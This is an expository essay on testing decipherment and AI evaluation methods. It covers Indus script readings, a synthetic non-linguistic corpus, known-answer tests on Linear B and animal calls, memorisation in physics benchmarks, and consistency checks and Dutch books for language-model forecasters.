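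Ugrashravas, a pseudonymous critic, had told yajnadevam privately that his method was loose enough to turn anything into Sanskrit. yajnadevam challenged the critic to decipher the US Constitution as Sanskrit, and Ugrashravas published an attempt in July 2025. It assigns each letter of the Latin alphabet a class of Sanskrit sounds, and the classes are almost identical to yajnadevam's. M, for example, can be either *k* or *kh*. yajnadevam's formula adjusts the number of signs for such ambiguities and divides it by 0.7. Ugrashravas calculates in *Unicity Distance History* that this gives a threshold of about 45 letters. By 14 July, Ugrashravas had translated 508 letters of the Constitution and had also read some of Nietzsche's German as Sanskrit with the same key.

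yajnadevam objected that the critic had calculated the threshold wrongly. According to Ugrashravas, in *The Pāṇini Protocol*, he said that the true figure was larger than the whole Constitution, and later that his understanding of the calculation had improved. A subsequent figure was 475 letters, which the critic's translation had also passed. The suggestion that the Constitution is too short creates a problem for yajnadevam's own reading. The Constitution has about 4,500 words, while the Indus corpus that Nair used has only about 11,000 signs. If a key with such similar sound classes needs more text than the Constitution, the Indus inscriptions are probably too short as well.

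The critic wanted the demonstration to succeed, chose the translations by hand and admits they are bad Sanskrit. The control therefore counts against yajnadevam only if his own translations are no better. Two people tried to measure this with software.

In *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, Nehrdich (2025) ran yajnadevam's readings through a Sanskrit parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence depend on one another, and counted the results that were not valid sentence structures, for example because they had more than one root or contained a loop. Samples from three bodies of genuine Sanskrit had error rates below 10%. The rate for yajnadevam's readings was close to that of random German or Icelandic text, and even Latin had a lower rate. Nehrdich spent only an evening on the test and describes it as a rough indication. A fairer test would compare the readings with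 real Sanskrit names and titles of about five signs, because a parser may struggle with short fragments in any language.

In a thread preserved as *pANDeya on yajnadeva attempt*, Rohan Pandey compared how often each sound occurs. The comparison used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the frequency of a sound in a reference text and Q(x) is its frequency in the readings. The divergence is zero if the frequencies are identical. Nearly all the genuine Sanskrit texts were within about 0.05 of one another, but yajnadevam's readings were about 0.7 from Sanskrit and 3.5 from English. Some of the gap may be because his scheme ignores differences such as *k* and *kh*. Merging the same sounds in the genuine texts before comparing them would show how much of the gap this explains.

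Ugrashravas reports that yajnadevam answered criticism of the grammar with "You don't know what the Harappans wrote" (Harappans is another name for the Indus people). This is true, but it does not help his case, because looser grammar means he needs more text.

### The dispute over entropy

Both the Tamil and the Sanskrit readings assume that the signs record speech. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs do not, and Sproat considers this the first serious case for that view. The three pointed out that the inscriptions are very short, long phrases rarely repeat and many signs occur only once. They also thought the signs were distributed like emblems.

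Rajesh Rao and colleagues replied in *Science* in 2009. They used conditional entropy, the same measure that Nair later applied to the shuffled inscriptions:

H = −Σ p(a, b) × log2 p(b | a)

Here p(a, b) is how often sign a comes immediately before sign b, and p(b | a) is the chance that b comes immediately after a. The entropy is low if one sign almost determines the next, and high if almost anything can follow. The entropy of the Indus signs fell in the range of natural languages. Systems such as DNA and the programming language Fortran fell outside it, according to Observatory's *Dig Labs Collaborative Research*.

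DNA and Fortran were poor controls for this question, because the rival theory was that the signs were emblems. Critics soon showed that intermediate entropy is easy to produce without language. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (Raghavendra, 2026) recounts how Sproat showed in 2010 that signs drawn independently at random fall in the same range if some are much more common than others. Four equally common signs have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.4 bits, even though no sign influences the next.

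In 2014, Sproat proposed a different measure, the share of sign repetitions within a text that are side by side. A corpus with a share above 0.10 is classified as non-linguistic, and the Indus corpus scores 0.575. Rao and colleagues contested this measure too.

Sproat also compared the Indus signs with real symbol systems, including totem poles, barn stars and Babylonian boundary stones carved with the symbols of gods. Real systems are better controls than random sequences, but researchers do not always agree on whether a system is writing. Sproat's controls included the symbols on Pictish stones in Scotland, which Rob Lee and colleagues had used entropy to classify as a written language in 2010. If Lee's team is right, the Pictish symbols cannot serve as an example of something other than writing.

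Nair used Sproat's collections, medieval-style coats of arms and early Mesopotamian accounts to set up two computer models of non-linguistic systems, one imitating heraldry and the other administrative codes. Nair then generated 100 artificial corpora with each model and compared them with the Indus inscriptions on the four points that Farmer and his colleagues raised.

| Measure | Indus | Heraldic model | Administrative model |
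|---|---|---|---|
| Average signs per text | 4.42 | 4.01 | 4.02 |
| Phrases of six or more signs found in several texts | 11 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of signs that occur only once | 33% | 10% | 44% |
| Tendency of common signs to keep to one position | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Neither model matches the Indus corpus on all four points. However, Nair set both models to copy the average length of the Indus texts, and the heraldic one missed, so the mismatch in the first row is a fault in that model, not a discovery about the script. The Indus score for position is within the range of the six real systems that Nair used to calibrate the models, from 0.02 to 0.16. The comparison rules out these two models of a non-linguistic system, but Nair warns that another design might give a different result.

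### An invented system that encodes no speech

Raghavendra built such a design with SIGIL, a computer program that produces inscriptions for a fictional administration. A seal can name a patron god, add some of the god's titles, identify a guild and a rank within it, list goods with tally marks, and end with an emblem that validates the inscription. The main corpus has 3,000 texts, which average 4.6 signs and use 419 different signs. The program stores each text's meaning beside it, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. People can dispute whether the Pictish stones record a language, but anyone can settle that question for SIGIL by inspecting the program.

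Before scoring anything, Raghavendra compiled a registry of 54 methods used on the Indus script and similar systems. A method qualified for exact scoring only if Raghavendra could reproduce its published Indus result and its authors had stated a clear rule for interpreting it. Six qualified. Raghavendra reconstructed another 18 whose authors had left out important details and listed 14 as purely descriptive. Missing data or rules blocked 10 more, and the last six were outside the study's scope.

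SIGIL gave the same outcome as the Indus corpus on all six exact tests, but none of the tests wrongly classified it as a language. Two test which direction a script runs in, and three test whether sign frequencies fit particular mathematical models, which they don't in either corpus. The sixth, Sproat's repetition measure, correctly classifies SIGIL as non-linguistic, with a score of 0.646.

The reconstructed methods provide better evidence that the statistics can mislead. SIGIL's conditional entropy is 3.61 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), between English letters at 2.42 and English words at 3.92. Lee's classifier, the one behind the claim about Pictish, labels it "writing: syllables", and gives the same label to all 27 variants that Raghavendra produced by changing the settings. Other results that researchers had taken as signs of language also recur:

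- In SIGIL, 39 signs account for 80% of the first positions and only ten account for 80% of the last. The corresponding numbers for the Indus script are 82 and 23.
- If someone deletes a sign, a statistical model can restrict the missing value to a short list that includes the right one in 85% of trials, compared with 74% for the Indus script.
- Rao and colleagues had found that Indus inscriptions from West Asia looked improbable to a model trained on those from the home region, and took this to mean that people abroad had adapted a flexible sign system. The texts from SIGIL's fictional trading outpost look improbable in the same way, because the outpost has its own gods and ordering habits.

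Raghavendra designed SIGIL with these statistics in mind. That would invalidate a test of prediction, but it is legitimate here because a single counterexample refutes the claim that only a language could produce such results.

One counterexample cannot show how often a non-language would pass. Suppose 90% of real writing systems have an entropy in the language range. If 1% of emblem systems do too, an entropy in that range has a likelihood ratio of 90 and is strong evidence of writing. If 80% of them do, the ratio is 1.1 and the entropy is almost no evidence. SIGIL is compatible with both figures, since it proves only that the share of emblem systems in that range is above zero. To estimate the share, researchers would need a large and varied collection of emblem systems that nobody had chosen or designed for their entropy.

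### One corpus read in three languages

Raghavendra also tested whether SIGIL could be deciphered. Since yajnadevam's published code does not specify a complete procedure, Raghavendra reconstructed one from its main ideas. A program assigns each sign a letter, which several signs can share, and searches for the assignment that divides the most texts entirely into dictionary words. The program is not given the true meanings.

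Raghavendra ran it in English, Sanskrit and Tamil. One version searched and scored the whole corpus. Another found its values from 70% of the texts and scored them on texts it had not used. It kept identical inscriptions together so that none could appear in both sets. A third version, for Sanskrit, added looser spelling and grammar rules, such as an optional *a* after a consonant.

| Language | Texts readable, whole corpus | Texts readable, held-out data | Average with random sign values |
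|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 74% | 7% |
| Sanskrit | 88% | 61% | 6% |
| Tamil | 68% | 44% | 9% |
| Sanskrit with looser rules | 97% | 93% | 28% |

All these readings are wrong, because there is nothing to read. A decipherer who compared the English result only with random values would see 83% against 7% and might consider the English reading proven. That comparison is unfair because the program searched for the best English values but did no such search for the random ones. The fair comparison is with Sanskrit and Tamil, since the program searched for the best values for those languages too, and they also scored well.

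The test also shows why one language coming first means little. With the same basic rules, Sanskrit ranks first on the whole corpus, but English does on the held-out data. Differences between the dictionaries and alphabets could produce either result. If Raj's three languages had been compared on SIGIL, one of them would have ranked first there too.

Testing on held-out data reveals some of the false fit. The basic Sanskrit reading scores 27 percentage points lower on held-out texts, but with the looser rules it scores only four points lower. Rules that make almost any string acceptable work just as well on new texts as on old ones, so a high score on held-out data is not enough to validate a permissive method.

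Raghavendra found a clearer warning by repeating the search on six resampled versions of the corpus with the looser Sanskrit rules. Each search produced values that made more than 93.5% of the texts readable, but the six sets agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values. For signs that occurred once or twice, the sets agreed less often than chance would predict. If the signs had real sound values and the method could find them, the searches should have agreed on most of the common signs.

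This test is harder to apply to yajnadevam's own reading, because his public code contains handwritten patterns for 32 sign headings but no complete search procedure and no rule for choosing between equally good solutions. Others can imitate his method, as Raghavendra and Ugrashravas did, but they cannot rerun it exactly until he specifies those steps.

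## Testing the method on cases already solved

Controls measure how readily a method confirms wrong answers, but a method can pass every control and still never find a right answer. Researchers can check for this with a known-answer test, in which they hide the answer to a solved case and see whether the method recovers it. For example, before using a program to read the Indus seals, they could run it on a script that scholars can already read.

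### How a known-answer test works

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a solved case that resembles the open one. For a script, this means a similar number of signs, a similar amount of text and similar knowledge of the language.
2. Keep the answer out of everything the method uses, including its training data.
3. Run the method with the settings it would have on the open case.
4. Score each output against the known answer.
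5. Decide how far the score carries over, by listing the ways in which the open case is harder and repeating the test with those difficulties added.

If the method attaches a confidence to each output, the test also gives a false pass rate. Suppose a program reads 1,000 words of a solved script and gets 670 right. It assigns high confidence to 600 of the right readings and 66 of the 330 wrong ones. If high confidence counts as a pass, the false pass rate is 66 ÷ 330, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is about 4.5, meaning that a right reading is about 4.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. About 90% of the high-confidence readings are right, compared with 67% of all readings.

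Such scores look more precise than they are. The 1,000 words all come from one script, so they amount to a single trial of whether the method works on scripts. If a method succeeds on every one of n solved scripts, the reasoning that applied to failed controls gives a lower limit:

lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 22% after two scripts and 74% after ten.

### Ugaritic and Linear B

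Computer scientists have tested programs on two scripts that people deciphered in the twentieth century. Scribes used one to write Ugaritic, a Semitic language of Bronze Age Syria, and the other, Linear B, to write an early form of Greek. The programs have to match words in the lost language with their cognates in a known one. Cognates are words with a common ancestor, such as English *night* and German *Nacht*.

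Benjamin Snyder and two colleagues published the first such program in 2010. They gave it a list of Hebrew stems, prefixes and endings, and showed it how each Hebrew word divides into them. It found the right Hebrew cognate for 60.4% of the Ugaritic words that had one. The program in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) reached 65.9% without this grammatical help.

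Their program receives a list of words from the lost language and a list from a known language, with no indication of which words are cognates. A neural network guesses the cognate of each lost word, letter by letter. The program counts the changes needed to turn each guess into each word on the known list, and picks the set of pairs that needs the fewest changes. It then trains the network on those pairs and repeats the process.

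| Test | Material | Cognates matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, every word has a partner | 2,214 cognate pairs | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic, many words have none | 7,353 Ugaritic and 41,263 Hebrew words | 65.9% |
| Linear B, every word has a partner | 919 Linear B and 919 Greek words | 84.7% |
| Linear B, about half have none | 919 Linear B words and 455 Greek names | 67.3% |

Guessing would score almost nothing on lists of this length, so luck can't explain the results. But the tests made the task easier in several ways. The program started with the right related language every time. The Linear B words came from a published lexicon, and Luo and colleagues removed some of the uncertain translations, which were probably among the hardest. Even in the harder Linear B test, every name on the Greek list had a Linear B match.

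The program also relies on assumptions about how languages change, for example that cognates keep their letters in the same order. When Luo and colleagues removed the part that enforces this, accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero. When they instead removed the step that chooses the best overall set of pairs, accuracy fell to 8.6%.

A user must also tell the program how many pairs to find, and it returns that number whether or not the languages are related. Given the Indus signs, it would produce a full set of matches with a list of Tamil words or a list of Japanese ones. Luo and colleagues tested it only on related languages, so their scores measure how well it finds cognates that exist, but not what its output would look like if there were none.

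In some solved cases, the correct answer is "no language." The SIGIL corpus, which Raghavendra invented, is one such case, and the dictionary search failed it three times by reading it as English, Sanskrit and Tamil. A program that did well on Linear B and found no convincing match for SIGIL would deserve more confidence than one that passed only the Linear B test.

The third step of the test, running the method with unchanged settings, is harder than it sounds. For Linear B, Luo and colleagues adjusted the program to expect about two Greek letters per sign. A decipherer could have made that adjustment without knowing the answer, because a script with 70 signs has too many to be an alphabet. They also started the program from several random points and kept the run that scored best under the program's own scoring rule, which doesn't require the answer either.

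For Ugaritic, they let each Hebrew word match up to three Ugaritic words because this "yields a better result". If "better" means more accurate, they needed the known answers to choose that limit, which nobody could do for an undeciphered script. Researchers can avoid this by choosing all the settings on one solved script and reporting the score on another.

### Calls with a known function

For animals, the solved cases are calls whose function biologists have worked out by watching the caller and its listeners. Julie Elie at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied zebra finches for more than a decade and helped identify roughly 11 types of call, including calls that signal hunger or danger and calls for staying in contact (Greenwood, 2026, *AI could help humans "talk" to birds*). Elie also wrote a program that classifies the calls by sound alone, but according to Scientific American,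 it could not always tell distress calls from aggressive ones.

Many such tests let the program learn from labelled examples. *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations* (2025) sets up one for marmosets, small monkeys with many types of call. A model trained on human speech turns each call into a string of symbols. A second program compares the string with those of labelled calls and assigns the call the type of the closest matches. A high score on such a test would show that the sound contains information about the call type, but not that a program could discover the types without labels, as it would have to for sperm whales.

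A program may also learn something other than the call. *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations* therefore compares calls from the same marmoset and from different ones. If the program places two different calls by one animal closer together than the same call by two animals, it has probably learned to recognise individual voices. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023) warns that AI algorithms are prone to such spurious correlations. Researchers can detect many of them by testing the program on animals and recording sessions that were not in its training data.

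The whale problem is closer to a test without labels, in which the program groups the calls and researchers then compare the groups with the known functions. Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and four colleagues ran this kind of test on toddlers. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study uses babies to find why AI fails to truly understand* identifies their paper as "The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI", published in *Current Biology* in 2026.

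Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026) describes a test on toddlers who could not yet talk, chosen because adults know, at least roughly, what their sounds mean. The toddlers were recorded when they were in distress, calling for a parent or asking for food. Three methods grouped the sounds: a standard acoustic analysis, a neural network trained on animal sounds, and another trained on adult speech.

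Both networks did better than the standard analysis, but their groups did not consistently match the three situations. The networks sometimes grouped sounds with different messages and sometimes separated sounds with the same message. The Jerusalem Post reports that people who listened to a toddler's sequence of sounds heard the urgency rise, but none of the models put the sounds in that order.

Hayadan calls the sample small and gives no scores, so the study is more useful as a counterexample than as a measurement. It shows that similar sounds need not have similar meanings. Yovel's talk *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026) describes grouping signals by physical similarity as the prevailing approach. A claim to have found the meanings of whale codas this way now needs other evidence.

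The result applies to whales only if the toddlers were a fair test. They were an easier case in that one of the networks had already learned from human speech, and no network has a comparable start with whales. But they may also have been a harder case, because a hungry toddler can also be distressed, so some of the mixed groups may reflect mixed situations. Animal calls may also be more uniform than a toddler's attempts to get food.

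### Messages that AI agents invent

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying artificial agents, because they can record what each message refers to. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a game. The sender sees a picture and transmits six symbols, each from a set of 64, and the receiver has to pick that picture out of ten. The networks start with no shared code and develop one during training. Receivers chose correctly 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the version of the game, compared with 14% when the messages were random.

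Levy and colleagues then trained a translator on the messages and a separate collection of English picture captions, without showing it which messages and captions belonged together. They scored each translation by its best match among five human captions of the picture the sender had seen. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores shared sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. Average BLEU scores for the four versions of the game ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, compared with 0.07 for a random baseline. The translations generally captured the main objects in a picture but missed many details.

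A low but non-zero BLEU score is hard to interpret, because a stock caption such as "a man standing in a field" would score above zero for many pictures without translating anything. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different picture would show how much of the score comes from generic wording.

The captions are also an imperfect answer key, because the researchers know which picture a message was about but not which of its features the symbols stand for. In one version of the game, all ten pictures show the same kind of thing, such as giraffes. A message that meant only "giraffe" would not help the receiver, so the symbols presumably encode some finer difference. A translation such as "a giraffe in a field" could miss that difference and still match the captions well. The translator scored 7.4 on this version, about the same as its 6.9 on the version with unrelated pictures.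 The researchers could test a translation more strictly by giving it to a person and asking which of the ten pictures it describes.

Success on one invented code is also a poor predictor of success on another. When Levy and colleagues tested translators on the same pictures, performance on one code did not correlate with performance on another, even when the codes came from two training runs of the same game. Whales differ from these agents far more than the agents differ from one another, so success on the agents' codes may not carry over to whale calls. The same concern applies to the low-resource human languages that researchers use as stand-ins for whale calls.

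### Memorised answers

Luo and colleagues trained their network from scratch, so it could not have learned about Linear B from published accounts. General-purpose language models have almost certainly been trained on such accounts. If one of them deciphers Linear B in a test, it may be reproducing the published sign values, and the result would be no evidence of how well it would do on the Indus script.

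A simple way to detect memorised answers is to withhold the evidence. A model that gives the right sign values without seeing any inscriptions must have memorised them. Experimenters can also replace the signs with arbitrary numbers, which should worsen the results of a method that relies on recognising the signs but not those of one that works from patterns in the text. A model could still recognise a famous text from its structure, so the safest test uses a case whose answer nobody has published.

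Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such cases in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. They asked experts for research-level problems with unpublished answers that would be easy to verify and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less to solve. Chandra and colleagues converted the answers into numbers to make the grading objective.

Chandra and colleagues ran each AI agent once with web search and once without. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and 46 without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Many of the problems require formulas from specialised papers that the agents did not receive, so the researchers conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

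Memorised answers would invalidate the test, and turning off web search cannot rule them out. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts used AI tools while solving their problems, and that answers could have leaked this way. Memorised formulas do not invalidate the test, because a model can also use them on an open problem.

Changing a solved problem makes it a better test for copying. One of the 50 problems starts from a published calculation about a black string, an extended relative of a black hole, in a five-dimensional spacetime, and asks for the result in four dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 both found the published formulas and applied them without adapting them as needed. Copying the formulas would have given the right answer to the original problem.

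*PHYRD* (2026) applies this idea to a whole benchmark. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. A model that relied on memory should do much worse on the changed problems, but they may also be harder, so a lower score does not prove memorisation. *PHYRD* will also add problems from newly published research, each with a date, so that evaluators can test a model only on problems that appeared after it finished training.

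### Solved cases that are too easy

Deciphered scripts, like the solved ciphers, do not fairly represent the unsolved cases. The Conversation's *Cracking the code* (2026) points out that every ancient language deciphered so far needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. Scholars have not agreed on either for the Indus script, so testing a method on solved scripts is likely to overstate how well it would do on that one.

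Suppose, generously, that there is a 20% chance that the Indus script records a language with a close relative on the program's word list. If the program would then match 67% of the cognates, and none otherwise, its expected accuracy falls to about 13%. This estimate still assumes that five-sign inscriptions are as easy to work with as the word lists for Linear B.

Researchers can measure the effect of a difficulty by adding it to the solved case. When Luo and colleagues included words with no match in the known language, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points on Ugaritic and 17 on Linear B. To test a program for use on the Indus script, researchers could also replace Greek with a more distant relative, cut the number of Linear B words and introduce several hundred signs. If the program failed long before the test resembled the Indus corpus, its original score would not be evidence that it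 could decipher the seals.

TheoPhysEval has a similar bias, since it could only include problems that someone had already solved. Chandra and colleagues also advised the experts to publish any important results instead of contributing them. The remaining problems use known techniques to extend an existing result. A score of 49 out of 50 is strong evidence that Astra can carry out such calculations, including new ones. It is weaker evidence that Astra can solve problems that need a new technique, and the agents did not have to choose a worthwhile problem themselves.

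A method's failure on an easy case is better evidence of how it will do on harder ones than a success is. If a program cannot match Linear B with Greek even when given a list of the right names, there is little reason to try it on a script with no known relative.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Chandra and colleagues originally marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's only remaining failure was a problem that no agent solved. It asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and involves some play on the wording of the question.

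Errors of this kind set a limit on the score that a model can get. If a model is right on a share a of the problems, the key is right on a share r, and their errors are independent and never coincide, then:

measured score = a × r

The better a model is, the more often its disagreement with the answer key means that the key is wrong. If the key is 90% correct, a model that is right 98% of the time would score only 88%, and about five in six of its apparent mistakes would be mistakes in the key. For a model that is right half the time, the figure is about one in eleven.

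Evaluators can find such errors by sending every disagreement back to an expert, preferably without revealing which answer came from the model. They should also recheck some matching answers, because the expert and the model may have used the same faulty formula. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and near-maximum scores.

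Sometimes the question itself is flawed. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their prompts did not fully specify which conventions to use, and their answer key accepts each convention the agents chose. This is reasonable when the choices are standard, but each extra answer a key accepts makes it easier for a wrong one to pass.

Biologists cannot check the label on an animal call by redoing a calculation, but they could test whether zebra finches themselves treat the calls as different. Greenwood reports that the finches were more likely to confuse calls with similar meanings than calls that merely sounded alike. If the human labels had been arbitrary, the mistakes should not have followed them. Sanders quotes Elie's colleague Frédéric Theunissen, who said that nobody had previously "actually tested whether animals agree with the human experts" that calls differ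 in meaning. The finches' mistakes support the experts' grouping of the calls, but they cannot show whether "distress" is the right English word for one of the groups.

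## Checking whether the answers are consistent with one another

A high score on solved cases may not carry over to an open one, so researchers also need checks that work on the open case itself. A consistency check tests whether several outputs can all be true together, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so researchers can tell before the tournament that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

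### Rules that the true answers must obey

Fluri and colleagues describe such checks with two conditions, P and Q:

P(x1, x2, …) ⇒ Q(y1, y2, …)

Here the x's are inputs to the model and the y's are the true answers, which nobody knows. P is a relation between the inputs, and people can verify whether it holds. If it does, the true answers must satisfy the relation Q. An evaluator finds inputs that satisfy P, runs the model on each and tests whether the outputs satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one output is wrong.

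| What people can verify about the inputs (P) | What must hold for the true answers (Q) |
|---|---|
| Two chess positions are the same with the sides swapped | The player to move has the same prospects in both |
| One question is the negation of another | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Two questions ask for the 100-metre world record in 2032 and in 2036 | The later record is no slower |
| Two defendants differ only in that one has committed more crimes | That defendant has no better claim to bail |

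A violation does not show which output is wrong, and all of them may be wrong. The check is also valid only if Q follows from P. If a paraphrase slightly changes a question, the correct answers to the two versions can differ, and the check will then count a correct model as inconsistent. Similarly, a rule that a coda must always have the same English translation would reject a correct translator if the coda's meaning depends on context.

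### Chess engines, forecasters and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tried the scheme in 2023 on Leela Chess Zero, whose estimates run from −1 to 1. They used four rules. Swapping the two sides should not change the estimate, and neither should rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the estimate. Playing the engine's recommended move should leave the estimate nearly the same, since the estimate is already based on the best play.

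| Change to the position | Positions tested | Estimate changes by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White a mating attack, and after it Leela gave Black a 0% chance. An amateur can see that the two estimates conflict without knowing what either should have been.

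The failure rate also depends on how the evaluator picks the positions. Fluri and colleagues searched for positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters those that produce the largest discrepancies. They found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random positions. Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

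Language models of that time did much worse on forecasts. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question and its negation, a violation is strong when the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the negation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
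| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column comes from an attempt to make GPT-4 more consistent by having it answer each question together with its opposite. This nearly eliminated strong violations of the negation rule but did not help with the other rules. The increases in the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance, since the Bayes' rule test had only 51 cases.

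In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. For 78 of the suspects (5%), it denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. This low rate is weak evidence that the other decisions were right, because a model that denied everyone bail would never be inconsistent in this way.

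### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. A bettor can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome occurs. If the bettor sells the forecaster both tickets, the forecaster pays $1.10. Exactly one ticket will win, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens.

A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a finite set of forecasts if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. An evaluator can therefore use the largest guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent the forecasts are, without knowing how the events turn out.

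Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied this idea to ten rules of probability. They imagine a bettor who trades with an automated market. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is:

profit = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their profit is about 0.057. The higher profit makes sense because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of the negation, while the second gives it 1%. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed the negation check 58% of the time.

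Checking one rule at a time can miss conflicts that involve many forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) therefore searched for the most profitable combination of bets on all the events together. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in each of four ranges and in combinations of them. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either. A bettor who splits one unit of stake equally among the three bets is certain to win a third of the 0.0334 difference.

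The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simpler measures of consistency. Adding questions to a set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a good score means little unless the evaluator also reports how many linked questions the model answered.

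### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

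Paleka and colleagues found that the strength of the relationship between inconsistency and forecasting error depends on the rule. On the market questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where models that broke the rule more often were slightly more accurate. Part of any such correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Comparing a weak model with a strong one therefore doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

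The forecasts of 0.6 for the event and 0.5 against it show how little consistency alone can guarantee. Lowering each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them consistent. The pair's Brier score then improves from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the event happens, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't. This improvement is certain, but it is only 0.0025, while whether the event happens changes the score by 0.1, or 40 times as much.

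Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that makes such repairs automatically. It became more consistent on the rules it repaired, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similarly uneven result from training a small model to forecast. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the model's inconsistencies fell by 15% overall, but the profit from its negation errors rose by 46%.

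Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They generated related questions for each original one, had GPT-5.1 answer them separately, and trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning. This cut consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

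Consistency probably explains little of that gain, since the smaller model had also learned from the outcomes of past questions. Yuan and colleagues compared the smaller model with a language model they had not trained for the task. The second model removed every violation, but its Brier score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts.

### The shuffle test for translations

A whale translator outputs sentences, not probabilities, so an evaluator needs some other relation between its outputs. Paradise and colleagues use the order of a conversation. Their shuffle test, ShufflEval, has five steps:

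1. Divide a recorded exchange into segments, for example one for each animal's turn.
2. Translate each segment alone.
3. Put the translated segments in a random order.
4. Ask a judge, in practice a language model, whether the original order or the shuffled one is more coherent.
5. Repeat with other random orders. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins.

The second step is the main protection against hallucination, because a translator that sees the whole exchange can invent a coherent story that has nothing to do with the source. Paradise and colleagues give three fluent English versions of one passage in Santali, a language of South Asia. One is about a religion, one about a railway line and one about children and wild animals, and a reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell which is genuine. If a translator invents each segment separately, nothing makes the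 segments follow from one another.

For a translation T with k segments, the loss is the share of shuffled orders that the judge prefers:

loss(T) = (1 ÷ (k! − 1)) × Σ ρ(T, π(T))

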